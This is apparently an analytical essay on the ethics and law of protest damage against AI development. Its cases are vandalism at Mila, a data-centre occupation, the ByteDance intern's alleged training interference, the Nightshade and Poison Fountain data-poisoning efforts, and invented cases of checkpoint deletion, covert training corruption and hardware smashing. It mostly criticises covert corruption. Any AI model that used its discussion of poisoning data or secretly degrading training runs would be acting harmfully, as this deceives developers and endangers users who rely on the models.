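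Late on 15 September 2026, as an AI summit opened in Montreal, vandals smashed several windows at Mila, the city's AI research institute, and sprayed slogans on the walls. Police believed that about ten people took part, according to the Canadian Press' *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (2026). *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that one slogan read "burn the data centers" and that vandals also hit an AI company's building nearby. Police arrested a 25-year-old woman near the scene, then released her without conditions. The Canadian Press did not report any charges.

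Under the LessWrong campaigner's definition, damaging the windows at Mila was violence but writing the slogans was not. Mila was an odd target because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, has warned about the dangers of advanced AI more prominently than almost any other scientist. The vandals may have been concerned about something else. Nobody had publicly explained the damage, so passers-by could infer the motive only from the slogans.

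Extinction Rebellion's protest at Meta's New York offices in the summer of 2025 was much milder. According to Morgan, two activists wrote messages such as "Meta Makes Kings" on the windows in spray chalk, which washes off.

### Protests that blocked access

Stop AI has broken the law mostly by blocking access to buildings. In February 2025 police arrested three members, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. That November someone from the public defender's office walked on stage at an event in San Francisco and served Altman with a subpoena to testify at their trial. Reichstadter and another member were still awaiting trial in February 2026. By then he had left the group, which says it removed him, and police had jailed him again for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI. He had also spent 30 days on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters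 without blocking anyone.

In the largest action, on 6 November 2026, hundreds of people forced their way onto the building site of a data centre in Amsterdam that Microsoft will lease. Geef Tegengas, a Dutch climate and justice group, organised it, and *Activists occupy site of Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that Extinction Rebellion and others joined in. It was part of a campaign by more than 100 groups across Europe for a moratorium on new data centres. *Taking on AI, capitalism and ecological harm* (Turki, 2026) reports that Geef Tegengas said the site would use as much electricity as all of Amsterdam's households and delay the building of 30,000 homes. Other protesters came because Microsoft sells software to the Israeli military.

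Hart van Nederland's *Alle 218 aangehouden demonstranten bij datacentrum weer vrij* (2026) reports that police arrested 218 people and had released all of them by the next day. The data centre was filing a complaint of trespass and damage, and police suspected some of those arrested of stealing from the site. Police said the protesters had entered *met geweld*. Like the German *Gewalt* in the Laepple case, the Dutch word can mean either force or violence, so the phrase doesn't show whether anyone was in danger. Microsoft said it respected people's right to express their views peacefully, but not actions that broke the law or endangered safety.

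If the allegations are true, the occupation counts partly as property damage. Hundreds of people went in, and a few may have broken things that the rest did not want broken. The Fort Benning organisers asked participants for their promise in order to prevent this problem.

None of these attacks or protests is known to have damaged an AI model. Other people have tried to damage models, including some who publish data meant to spoil any model trained on it. In 2024, the Chinese company ByteDance accused an intern of disrupting its model training.

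## Deleting code, corrupting training and breaking hardware compared

The damage alleged at ByteDance was not physically visible. Philosophers developed most of their arguments about property damage with physical objects such as windows, draft files and warheads in mind. Some of those arguments change when the damage is to a computer file, or to a model that still runs, but badly.

The answers below assume that the person acts for political reasons and doesn't want to hurt anybody.

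| Question | Deletion | Corrupting a training run | Hardware damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it use force? | No | No | Yes |
| Who could be hurt? | Nobody, if the model is unfinished; its users, if it is in service | People who later trust the spoiled model | Staff, guards and fire crews, and customers of other services on the site |
| Can the person do it openly? | Yes, by reporting it at once | No, because it works only while nobody knows | Yes, by staying at the scene |
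| Can the owner restore the loss? | Quickly if a copy survives, otherwise only by redoing the work | Only after somebody notices | Usually, by replacing the machines |
| Does it deceive colleagues? | Not if the person reports it | Yes, for as long as it lasts | Not if the person stays |
| Does it convey a message? | Only with an explanation | Not while it is secret | To some extent, and more with an explanation |

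Corrupting training appears less gentle than breaking hardware by nearly every measure other than force. Only hardware damage plainly involves force, so someone who defines violence narrowly could still conclude that deletion and corruption are the gentler methods.

### Deletion and lost work

Deleting a checkpoint takes almost no physical force, so Malm wouldn't call it violent, and Sharp wouldn't either unless it was meant to injure someone. Marcou's definition is slightly wider, since it includes force applied "directly or indirectly" and harm to property. But typing a command takes no more force than sending an email, so deletion wouldn't count as violent under his definition either.

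Marcou could still call some deletions violent because of who they put at risk. He thinks blocking a road is normally nonviolent but can become violent if it cuts off a hospital's emergency wing and the protesters are reckless about injuring someone. Deleting software that doctors are using seems to be the same kind of act. Since he agrees with Raz that an ambulance drivers' strike isn't violent, he presumably sees a difference between withholding help and obstructing it, and deleting a working system is obstruction.

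Deleting an unfinished model is much easier to defend because nobody relies on it yet. A person can destroy something very expensive without any patient or customer noticing, which is probably the best argument for deletion.

The argument that an act without force isn't violent is therefore sound in many cases, but it settles less than its defenders hope, because the act can still harm people. The engineers who built the model lose their work, though they have been paid for it and most will get over it. The loss can be more personal in a small project. Wiping out a commercial model mainly hurts a company, whereas a graduate student who loses the only results of an experiment may lose the thesis as well.

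Marcou would not count the student's distress as the kind of harm that makes an act violent. He follows the English courts, one of which dismissed distress and panic as "mere emotions" that fall short of injury. That seems the right way to limit the word "violence", since otherwise any upsetting protest would be violent. But it doesn't answer the student's complaint, because the seriousness of property damage doesn't depend only on the force used. Burning a novelist's only manuscript, for example, is worse than breaking her window, although breaking the window takes more force.

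The loss from deletion depends on the age of the newest surviving copy. If training costs *c* dollars a day and that copy is *t* days old, the developer must spend roughly *c* × *t* to get back to where it was. Suppose a run uses 10,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, or $480,000 a day. If the newest copy is six hours old, deletion wastes about $120,000 and six hours of work. If it is sixty days old, the same act wastes nearly $29 million and two months. The smaller loss is comparable to a dent in a nose cone, while the larger is sabotage on a scale that few Plowshares groups have approached.

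Damage that the owner can reverse is still a loss. Marcou describes an English case in which antinuclear protesters drew the victims of Hiroshima on a pavement in paint that would have washed away within days. The court treated this as criminal damage because the authorities had paid to clean it off. A developer that restores a checkpoint also has to find out whether the same person tampered with anything else, which could take far longer than copying back one file.

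Whether another copy exists also affects which argument the person can use. Deleting something that the developer can restore within hours may be a fair way to make a point, but on Manson's theory it defends nobody, because the training goes on. Deleting the only copy might delay the danger, but it is much harder to present as an appeal to the public. Facts that support a claim of civil disobedience will therefore usually weaken a claim of defence of others, and vice versa.

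What the person knew about whether another copy existed also matters. Suppose an engineer deletes a model, assuming the company has another copy, but it doesn't. She meant to do symbolic damage, but she risked other people's work, and judging her only by her intentions would be generous.

Deletion is also hard to see. The Catonsville Nine burned draft files in the open, and anyone who saw the photographs could work out roughly what they were against. A file deleted in protest looks the same as one lost by accident, and the company can decide to tell nobody, so the message has to come almost entirely from what the person says afterwards.

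### Virtual sit-ins

Philosophers have already debated politically motivated damage without force in the case of denial-of-service attacks on websites, which some activists call virtual sit-ins. These activists point out that the students' sit-ins at lunch counters also worked by taking up seats.

Kenneth Einar Himma, an American philosopher who has written about the ethics of hacking, doubts the comparison. Hacktivists, people who use hacking as a form of protest, usually hide their identities, whereas the students sat in plain view and let the police take them away. Himma also worries that an attack on a busy website affects many people who have no part in the dispute, some of whom may never learn why the page wouldn't load.

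Robin Celikates and Daniel de Zeeuw take a broader view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they are willing to count attacks by Anonymous, a loose network of hackers, as civil disobedience. Their examples include Operation Avenge Assange, a 2010 campaign against companies that had stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks. Many participants joined partly for fun, but Celikates and de Zeeuw don't think protesters have to be solemn.

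Delmas takes a position between these two. She treats covert and anonymous acts as uncivil, but leaves open whether they are justified. She also thinks hacktivism covers several different things, including whistleblowing and vigilantism, and that calling all of it civil disobedience obscures the differences.

Himma seems right that anonymity weakens the comparison with sit-ins, but the comparison still has something in it. A website comes back when the volunteers stop, just as the seats at a lunch counter became free when the students left. The disruption also depends on how many people join in, so it gives the public some idea of how many people care. (Attackers who take over strangers' computers to do the work lose this argument, because the strangers never agreed to protest.)

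Neither point helps someone who deletes a model. The model is still gone when she stops, and one person with the right password can do as much damage as a thousand people. Celikates defines civil disobedience as a collective act of protest, so even his generous account doesn't easily cover an employee who acts alone. The nearest AI equivalent of a virtual sit-in would be a large group of employees halting a training run and refusing to restart it, while leaving everything intact. That would be hard to distinguish from a strike, and much easier to defend than deletion.

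### Corrupting a training run

A developer soon notices that a model has been deleted but keeps trusting the result of a corrupted training run, and the people who use that result may trust it too.

A Fortune (2025) article about research on deliberately poisoning training data quotes a researcher who feared that someone could make a model refuse to help particular groups, such as speakers of a certain language. He thought people would easily notice a model that refused every request, but might well miss one that was only somewhat impaired. He was describing an attacker who wants to hurt those groups. A saboteur may want only to make the model worse, but can't be sure who will be harmed as a result.

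Among the older cases, tree spiking is the closest parallel to corrupting training, because the danger falls later on a worker who had no reason to expect it. But tree spikers could at least warn the loggers. Saboteurs who warn a developer that its model is corrupted give it reason to discard the model, and the effect is then much the same as deletion.

A saboteur might reply that developers test their models before releasing them. If the tests reveal the fault only at the end of a long training run, the developer loses months of work and no user is harmed. This could happen, but it relies on the developer's tests to protect the public from a fault that the saboteur has tried to hide. Someone who trusts the developer to test that well has less reason to fear what it is building.

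Corrupting training could also work against the saboteur's own cause. Safety researchers study today's models partly to learn what later ones might do, and they would draw wrong conclusions from a model with secret faults. The faults might also make the model less predictable, and unpredictability is much of what worries people who fear advanced AI.

Deleting code betrays colleagues' trust once, whereas corrupting training requires a person to deceive them every day. When the results look strange, they will spend weeks looking for the cause, and the person who caused the problem has to pretend to help. The colleagues may also start to suspect each other.

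Secretly corrupting a product isn't always wrong. During the Second World War, forced labourers in German arms factories deliberately made faulty ammunition and deceived their overseers, and few people would say they should have confessed afterwards. But they could not resign or speak publicly, and the people who relied on their shells were soldiers fighting an aggressive war. An AI engineer can resign and speak publicly, and the people who rely on the model may be students, nurses or small businesses.

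The forced labourers weren't practising civil disobedience either, and they had no need to. Their example supports secret corruption as resistance to a murderous regime, but it gives little help to someone who wants to present such corruption as protest. Someone who corrupts a training run fails if the damage is discovered, whereas Plowshares activists want people to find the damage they do.

### The ByteDance intern

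In August 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed Tian Keyu, an intern who was a graduate student at Peking University. According to TechNode (2024), the company alleged that in June and July he had tampered with code and disrupted model training for his team's research because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources.

The story became public in October in a much more dramatic form. According to Fortune (2024), posts on Chinese social media described something like a virus planted in the company's training system and put the damage at up to $10 million. Some claimed that the intern had attended meetings about the problem while "pretending to be clueless." ByteDance said the damage figures were greatly exaggerated. In a statement quoted by Futurism, it accused the intern of malicious interference with a research project but said its commercial products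 and large models were unaffected.

In November it sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Insurance Journal (2024) noted that such a large claim against an intern was unusual. According to company insiders quoted in the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), ByteDance at first left the matter to his university, but decided to sue because he kept denying responsibility, blamed another intern and complained to the police that people were spreading rumours about him.

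The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, a sixteenth of what the company had asked for, and to forfeit his pay. 凤凰网's *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇获近3000万美元融资，创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (2026) describes the judgment, which Bloomberg saw. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026.

By then Tian had raised nearly $30 million for his own company and had begun to give his side. He now admits interfering with another intern's work, but denies doing it to get more computing power for himself. He says the intern had been stopping other people's programs and the team's leaders had done nothing about it, so he did the same to the intern, which he called a "vigilante act". *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (杨, 2026) summarises an interview in which he said that he had done it about five times in ten days and that "poisoning" was the wrong word. He apologised to the company and accepted the court's award.

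Several former colleagues dispute this. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) describes a document in which named witnesses say that the interference lasted four months, affected an intern's research project and a video-generation project that mattered to the company's strategy, and took up support staff's time.

The case can't show much about principled sabotage, because nobody involved was trying to change a law or public policy. The dispute seems to have been about how members of one team treated each other. But someone with a nobler cause would face some of the same difficulties. Two years and a lawsuit later, the two sides still disagree about whether the interference lasted ten days or four months, and whether the motive was a grievance over resources or a rough kind of justice.

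Openness would have helped with both. Someone who reports the damage at once, before anyone has accused them, has little to gain by understating it. Openness also reassures people about the person's motive, as Rawls noted. Tian may be telling the truth about his reasons, but he gave them publicly only after he had been caught, dismissed and sued.

On either account, the person whose work suffered most directly was another intern, who had little say in what ByteDance did with AI.

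Tian says he only stopped programs or made them stall, which would make the act close to an interruption. His former colleagues describe something much worse. Delmas's word "vigilantism" fits Tian's own account better than "civil disobedience" does, because he was punishing someone he thought had misbehaved and was not appealing to anybody.

### Artists' images and other people's training data

Artists can spoil training data without touching an AI company's property. In January 2024 a University of Chicago team led by the computer scientist Ben Zhao released Nightshade, a program that alters pictures in ways people can hardly see. Artists apply it to their own work before posting it online, and an image generator trained on enough of these pictures learns to make mistakes. Zhao's team said they wanted to make training on unlicensed pictures expensive enough that companies would prefer to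 pay for a licence.

Nightshade barely counts as property damage. An artist who uses it changes only her own picture, and a company's model gets worse only if the company copies the picture and trains on it. She also has no duty to post pictures that are convenient for training.

Owning the picture doesn't excuse everything, though. An office worker whose sandwiches keep disappearing from the fridge may oversalt them, but she may not poison them, even though they are hers. Whether her response is acceptable depends on how much harm it does and whether that harm falls on the thief. Making an image generator draw a cat when someone asks for a dog is closer to oversalting. It also harms the generator's users, but only slightly.

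Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in 2026, invites people who run websites to help corrupt the data that AI companies collect for training. Its anonymous organisers agree with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, that machine intelligence threatens humanity, and they want to damage AI systems.

Website owners who join may have much the same reasons as the artists. AI companies collect their pages without paying, often repeatedly, and they pay for the traffic. Spoiled data could let the owners reserve good material for companies that ask and pay. An artist who uses Nightshade has what she wants once companies leave her pictures alone or pay for them. But the organisers' stated aim is to damage machine intelligence, and a licence fee wouldn't achieve that.

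Faults in a language model could also do more damage than faults in an image generator, because people ask chatbots about their symptoms and use them to write software. The spoiled material may also reach universities and small non-profit projects that collect data from the same websites.

Both efforts are more open than secretly corrupting a training run from inside a company. Their makers announced them, so developers know that some of the data they collect may be spoiled, much as loggers might see a sign that some of the trees ahead have spikes in them. The warning lets developers protect their users by checking the data more carefully. But developers still don't know which data is spoiled, and the warning doesn't help users if developers are careless.

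In theory, Poison Fountain has an advantage over attacks on a single company, because spoiling public data might slow down everybody who uses it, so no rival could pull ahead. In practice, the richest companies can probably afford the best filtering and the most licensed data, so the campaign may hold back small developers more than the ones its supporters fear. It could also push companies to buy or produce more of their data, which would cost them money but might not delay them much.

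Nightshade can therefore be defended as self-protection, without appealing to a theory of civil disobedience. Poison Fountain does fairly well on Marcou's communication test because its public message is clear. It does less well on his safeguarding test because its supporters can't know who will rely on the models they hope to corrupt. They could answer that the risk to any one user is tiny and that companies are responsible for checking what they sell. Both points are true, but the campaign succeeds only to the extent that those checks fail.

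### Breaking hardware

Hardware damage is the closest of the three to the Plowshares pattern, in that a broken machine is easy to see and the person who broke it can stand next to it. The main difficulty is keeping people safe.

Marcou contrasts sabotaging a factory at night, when no workers are there, with doing similar damage while people are at risk. A large data centre runs around the clock, with guards and technicians always on site. Its equipment carries powerful electric currents, so breaking it can injure both the saboteur and whoever comes to repair it. A fire would also endanger firefighters, whatever the motive for the sabotage.

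Damage to a data centre can also harm people who have never been near it. In September 2025 an accidental fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, took more than 600 public systems offline and destroyed a large store of civil servants' files that had no backup. An attacker targeting only an AI company could cause similar harm at a site the company shares with others. The attackers who cut power cables in Berlin also harmed tens of thousands of households indiscriminately.

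Outsiders usually can't tell what a particular machine is doing. The same kind of building may hold a chatbot, a bank's accounts and a hospital's appointment system, sometimes for different customers of one cloud provider. Activists who damage a warhead casing know in advance that it has only one purpose, and they can be sure that they won't destroy unrelated data such as medical records.

Smashing one machine among thousands would barely affect the work, because the owner can normally replace it and resume training from a checkpoint. Small-scale hardware damage is therefore almost purely symbolic, whatever the person hoped to achieve. Stopping a large run for long would need something closer to an attack on the building or its power supply, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without being reckless about other people's safety.

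Hardware damage can therefore be safe or delay AI development, but not both. This is a problem for people who justify it as defence of others. It matters less to those who only want to make a point, though a rack of computers is a poor symbol compared with a warplane.

### Three invented cases

Marta is an engineer who believes her company's new model will be dangerous. Her managers have refused her request to stop the training run. She deletes the latest checkpoint, knowing that a copy from the day before survives. She tells her manager within minutes and publishes a statement under her own name.

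Neil works at the same company and has the same fears. He secretly corrupts the training run, keeps going to meetings and intends never to tell anyone.

Joan, who is not an employee, smashes one machine in a data centre used to train AI models. She then puts down her hammer, tells the nearest guard exactly what she has broken and waits for the police.

On the strict view, which counts all property damage as violence, Marta, Neil and Joan have all broken the nonviolence condition, even though Marta and Neil used no force. Sharp's version is easier to accept here. It implies that none of the three was violent, as long as nobody was meant to get hurt, and that none was taking nonviolent action either. Both views put Marta and Neil in the same class, though most people would want to know which of the two they were dealing with before forming an opinion.

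Marcou's tests give different results for these cases. Marta easily passes the safeguarding test because nobody was using the half-trained model. She probably passes the communication test too, since she damaged the thing she objects to and explained why. A private confession to her manager would not have been enough, because the company could have kept it quiet and the public would have had no message to recognise.

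Neil fails the communication test as long as he keeps his secret. Whether he fails the safeguarding test depends on what he expects to happen to the model. If he knows the company might release it with faults that could hurt people, he is risking harm to strangers, and it is hard to see what would justify that when he could speak out instead.

Neil might change his mind and confess. Some philosophers accept that a person can act covertly and still be a civil disobedient by taking responsibility afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Edward Snowden, who secretly copied documents about American surveillance and then explained in public what he had done. But Snowden took the documents in order to release them, which ended the secrecy. Neil's sabotage works only while it is secret, so confessing ends it. If he confesses before the company releases the model, he will have protected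 its users and will be in roughly Marta's position, with months of deception to answer for as well.

Joan used force, and Marcou would call her violent if the damage was more than trivial, but she can still pass both tests. She attacked one machine, made sure nobody would touch it unawares, and stayed to explain herself. She is most open to criticism over what she knew about the site. If the machine also served a hospital and she hadn't tried to find out, she was at best careless, and Marcou would call her reckless if she realised that it might serve one.

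Joan is also the closest to the Plowshares activists, who used hammers too. Marta shares their openness and their willingness to face the consequences, but she acted alone, without the months of discussion that helped them agree on limits. She also broke her employer's trust by misusing the access it had given her, a wrong the women who damaged the Hawk did not commit because they had no such duty to British Aerospace. She could answer that employees are often the only people who know enough to object, which is why many people admire whistleblowers who break the same kind of trust.

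Her action would have been harder to defend if she had deleted the only copy. She would then have decided for everyone that the model should not exist, and her statement would have been more an announcement than an appeal. Adams worries about force that replaces argument, but deleting the only copy would have replaced argument even though it involved no force.

Even the mildest form of Marta's act raises Marcou's question of whether she could have sent the same message without damaging anything. She could have resigned and published the same statement. A deleted checkpoint might make the news when one more resignation would not, but Jacob Coxon's resignation did make the news, and the reports could concentrate on his warning because he hadn't destroyed anything.

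## What the law calls damage, violence and terrorism

Marta, Neil and Joan would all have broken the law in both the United States and Britain. The offence and its seriousness would depend on definitions that legislators mostly wrote with other people in mind. In both countries, "damage" and "violence" have more than one legal meaning, and the definition of terrorism can cover people who never meant to hurt anyone.

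### Damage to data

American prosecutors would probably charge Marta and Neil under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The act defines damage as any impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data, a program or a system. Deleting a checkpoint makes data unavailable and corrupting a training run impairs its integrity, so both count as damage even though the machines still work. The maximum sentence for intentionally causing such damage is ten years in prison if losses reach $5,000. It rises to twenty years if the person recklessly causes serious injury, and to life if they recklessly cause a death. Neil is more exposed to these longer sentences than Marta, because strangers may come to rely on the model he corrupted.

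An employer that gives an engineer a password has not necessarily authorized her to do damage with it. Michael Thomas, who managed computers for a Texas software company, deleted hundreds of its files in 2011 and resigned. He argued that he was authorized because deleting files was part of his job. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 2017, reasoning that permission to delete files as part of the work is not permission to damage the employer. Marta and Neil would presumably lose if they made the same argument.

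The Act hardly applies to Joan, because it is aimed at people who gain access to computers or send commands to them, and hitting a machine with a hammer involves neither. She would face an ordinary state charge such as vandalism, and its seriousness would depend mostly on the cost of the machine.

English law used to stretch the idea of damage to cover data. The Criminal Damage Act 1971 protects only tangible property, but in *Cox v Riley* (1986) a court convicted a worker of damaging a circuit card that controlled a saw because he had wiped its programs. Parliament then passed the Computer Misuse Act 1990, and under the current rule, changing a computer's contents counts as damage only if it impairs the computer's physical condition. Under English law, then, Marta has not committed criminal damage.

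She has still committed a crime with the same ten-year maximum. The 1990 Act punishes unauthorised acts by people who intend to hinder access to data or impair its reliability, or who are reckless about whether they do. "Reliability" is an almost exact description of what Neil attacked. If an unauthorised act creates a significant risk of death, injury or serious harm to national security, the maximum sentence is life.

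### Force against property

Several American laws depend on whether an offence is a "crime of violence". For example, a noncitizen sentenced to a year or more for one can face deportation. The general definition, in section 16 of the federal criminal code, covers any offence that has as an element the use, attempted use or threatened use of physical force against "the person or property of another". Like the strict view, it counts force against property as violence. The Armed Career Criminal Act, which lengthens the sentences of armed repeat offenders, uses nearly the same words but leaves out property, and lists arson and crimes involving explosives separately.

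Section 16 covers less than its wording suggests. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that a Texas conviction for graffiti was not a crime of violence, because marking a wall doesn't involve violent force. The court was applying a part of the definition that the Supreme Court later struck down as too vague. Courts also usually look at the wording of the offence and ignore what the defendant did. A person can break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act without using force, so Marta and Neil would not have committed a crime of violence, even if Neil's model later injured someone. Joan's conviction might not count as one if her state's vandalism law covered painting slogans as well as smashing things.

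In England, the Public Order Act 1986 counts "violent conduct towards property" as violence for the offences of riot and violent disorder, but not for affray. Violent disorder requires at least three people to use or threaten violence together, in a way that would make a reasonably firm bystander fear for their safety, though no bystander needs to be present. Joan could not have committed this offence alone, but she and two friends might have committed it by breaking machines with hammers in an empty building.

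A 2026 openDemocracy article was wrong about the 1986 Act when it said that an incident is nonviolent in law if it involves no violence to people, even if it damages property. The claim is also too simple for human rights law, which protects peaceful protest. In a 2022 ruling prompted by the toppling of a slave trader's statue in Bristol, the Court of Appeal said that violence can include violence to property. But English judges don't treat all damage as violent, and a protest that causes significant damage may keep some protection, depending on how the protesters went about it.

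| Rule | Deletion | Corrupting a training run | Hardware damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Damage" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (US) | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| "Crime of violence" in section 16 (US) | No | No | Depends on the state offence |
| Criminal Damage Act 1971 (England and Wales) | No, unless it physically harms the machine | No, unless it physically harms the machine | Yes |
| Computer Misuse Act 1990 (UK) | Yes | Yes | Possibly, though the 1971 Act fits better |
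| "Violence" in the Public Order Act 1986 (England and Wales) | No | No | Yes, though violent disorder needs three people |

### Sabotage and terrorism in American law

The federal offence of sabotage is much narrower than the sabotage Malm defends. It covers only damage to defence property done with intent to "injure, interfere with, or obstruct the national defense". Prosecutors in the Y-12 case argued that the complex was vital to national defence and that the three activists had meant to interfere with it.

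The appeal court thought this argument too loose. It held that the government had to prove that the activists meant to reduce the country's capacity to wage war or defend itself, or knew that their actions were practically certain to do so. Blowing up a factory that made weapons parts would meet that test, but cutting fences and splashing blood did not. The court also threw out the sentences for property damage, because the sabotage convictions had probably made them longer.

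Armed forces now use AI models, so some models might count as defence property. The Y-12 ruling would probably protect Marta from a sabotage conviction if she deleted a checkpoint knowing that a copy survived, but probably not if she deleted the only copy of a model that she knew the military was about to rely on. The ruling therefore gives more protection to people who do symbolic damage than to people who succeed in stopping something.

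American law also defines a "federal crime of terrorism" as any of a list of offences when its purpose is to sway the government by intimidating or coercing it, or to get back at the government for something it has done. For such a crime, the sentencing guidelines steeply raise the seriousness of the offence and treat the person as though they had the worst possible criminal record.

In Jessica Reznicek's case, this terrorism enhancement raised the recommended range from 37–46 months to 210–240 months. She received eight years, well below the higher range. She argued on appeal that she had attacked a private company, not the government. The appeal court did not rule on that argument, because the sentencing judge had said she would have imposed eight years anyway. That may be true, but it is hard to know how much a recommendation of 17.5 to 20 years affects what a judge considers lenient.

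The list of offences includes damage to energy facilities, damage to federal property, and fire or explosives used against commercial property. It also includes intentional computer damage that threatens public health or safety, affects a government defence computer, or affects ten or more computers within a year. Large training runs use far more than ten computers, so a prosecutor could argue that Marta's deletion was on the list. Joan's single hammer blow to a private company's machine does not seem to be. To count as terrorism, Marta's deletion would also have to be an attempt to intimidate or coerce the government. Publishing her reasons is not intimidation or coercion, but threatening to delete more models until Congress banned them might well be.

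### The Filton case

The British definition of terrorism does not require coercion. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, terrorism is the use or threat of certain actions to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. The action must be designed to influence a government or intimidate a section of the public. These actions include "serious damage to property" and serious disruption of an electronic system, as well as serious violence against a person and endangering life.

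The most important test of the property clause came from Palestine Action, a British group founded in 2020 to shut down the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems. On 6 August 2024 some of its activists drove a prison van through the shutter of an Elbit factory at Filton, near Bristol, and smashed drones and other equipment with sledgehammers. Insurers paid out £1.175 million. One activist, Samuel Corner, hit a police sergeant in the back with his sledgehammer and fractured her spine.

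After a first jury failed to agree, a second convicted Corner and three others of criminal damage. It also convicted Corner of inflicting grievous bodily harm. The prosecution had not charged them with terrorism. But a judge in England must treat an offence as more serious if it had a "terrorist connection", and the prosecution argued that the criminal damage had one.

In *R v Head and others*, Mr Justice Johnson (2026) agreed. He rejected the defence's argument that damage to property could count only if it put people at risk. Parliament had listed the kinds of action as alternatives, he said, so damage alone could be enough. He called this extension "highly controversial" but said it was Parliament's choice. He also held that "serious" was a very demanding standard in a definition of terrorism, and found that the damage at Filton met it.

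He rejected part of the prosecution's case. The four wanted to stop Israel from using the weapons, and he held that preventing a government from doing something differs from influencing its policy. But he was sure that they also meant to influence the British government and to intimidate people who worked for Elbit and its business partners. He based this partly on their red boiler suits, the cameras they wore and the footage posted on social media.

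Philosophers tend to look more kindly on damage that carries a public message, but in this ruling the message was part of what made the damage terrorism. Suppose Marta deleted the only copy of a large model and published a statement urging Parliament to regulate AI. She would arguably have seriously disrupted an electronic system to influence the government. Neil, who wants only to stop the model and intends to tell nobody, would not be trying to influence anyone. The definition therefore fits the open protester better than the secret one, which seems perverse. Neil could still face a life sentence, though, if his corrupted model put lives at risk.

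Openness has legal advantages. Johnson quoted Lord Hoffmann, who wrote in a 2006 House of Lords case about anti-war protesters that civil disobedience has "a long and honourable history in this country". Hoffmann described a convention in which protesters avoid excessive damage and accept the penalty, and in return prosecutors show restraint and judges take the protesters' conscience into account. This convention allows some damage, so it is closer to Scheuerman's view than to the strict view.

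The Filton four did not benefit from it. In *R v Charlotte Head and others Sentencing Remarks* (2026), Johnson said this was because they had shown no restraint and still maintained that their conduct was lawful. The first reason is strong, especially since he found them reckless about injuring anyone who might have been behind the shutter. The second is questionable, since Plowshares defendants usually plead not guilty too.

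The sentencing guideline for the worst ordinary cases of criminal damage suggests up to four years. Johnson started at five and went up to seven for aggravating factors, including the terrorist connection. He increased the sentences less than he otherwise would have because the four had not intended to injure anyone when they did the damage and wanted to save Palestinian civilians. He reduced them for good character and personal circumstances, leaving terms of between five and six years for the damage. Corner received another three years and eight months for the attack on the sergeant. Rozenberg points out in *Activists, not terrorists* that none of the four was convicted of a terrorism offence.

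The finding nevertheless restricts early release and requires the four to keep the police informed about such things as bank accounts and foreign travel for 15 years. Verfassungsblog's *Palestine Action and the UK’s Expanded Terrorist-Connection Sentencing Regime* (2026) objects that a judge made this finding after the jury had finished its work. It asks whether prosecutors will now charge people with ordinary crimes and leave the question of terrorism until sentencing. When Parliament debated the rule, the government argued that judges decide many facts at sentencing and must be just as sure as a jury. That argument is reasonable for most facts but weaker for terrorism, because the stigma and the restrictions may outlast the prison term.

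The four have appealed against the terrorism finding. *Filton 4 appeal* (2026), a notice from their supporters Free the Filton 25, gives the hearing dates as 10 and 11 December 2026.

### The ban on Palestine Action

On 20 June 2025 Palestine Action activists broke into the Royal Air Force base at Brize Norton and damaged two aircraft with spray paint. The home secretary decided the same day to ban the group as a terrorist organisation, although experts had been advising her on a ban since March. Since the ban took effect on 5 July, it has been a crime to belong to the group or to invite support for it.

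The High Court quashed the ban in February 2026. It held that the ban interfered too much with free speech and protest, because the group's terrorist activity had not yet reached the scale that would justify a ban. But in a passage that Johnson quotes, the judges said that the hallmarks of civil disobedience were "emphatically not the hallmarks" of the group's campaign, because it relied on intimidation and showed no restraint.

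On 15 June, five appeal judges restored the ban. The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) explains that they thought the High Court had given the home secretary too little latitude on national security. They also gave weight to the group's secrecy and to signs that its attacks were becoming more serious. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v R (Ammori)* (2026), they acknowledged that banning a group whose main aim is to damage property is unusual, and that many people might now be afraid to express lawful support for Palestinians. Green (2026), in *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law*, comments that an already broad law now comes with broad ministerial powers.

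The judges contrasted Palestine Action with the suffragettes, who in their view operated "transparently in the open". Hearst (2026), in *‘A fantasy’*, reports that commentators disputed this history. The suffragettes' arson campaign of 1913 gave them good reason to. A court applying the Terrorism Act to that campaign could easily find serious damage to property designed to influence the government.

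Huda Ammori, a co-founder of the group, took the case to the Supreme Court, which heard it on 4 and 5 November. Her lawyers argued that only three of the group's 385 actions met the definition of terrorism. The Home Office replied that terrorism need not involve violence or an intent to endanger life. The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026) reports that the court reserved judgment and that police had arrested more than 3,000 people since the ban. The justices had not ruled by early December, so the ban remains in force.

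The ruling will matter to any group that organises damage to AI systems in Britain. The definition of terrorism is not limited to attacks on arms factories, and its clause on electronic systems could cover mass deletion of AI models. If the government banned such a group, a person could commit a crime by holding up a placard in its support, even if they had never damaged anything.

### The necessity defence

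Protesters often plead necessity. American courts generally require that the harm be imminent, that there be no legal alternative, that the act be reasonably likely to prevent the harm, and that it do less harm than it prevents. These conditions resemble Manson's, but judges apply them more strictly, and often bar the jury from considering the defence, either before or during the trial.

In 1985 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that the Plowshares Eight were not entitled to a justification defence. The defence required a clear and imminent harm, not a "debatable or speculative" one, and an act that could reasonably be expected to avoid it. In the court's view, nuclear war was not imminent in that sense, and denting two missile nose cones would not prevent it.

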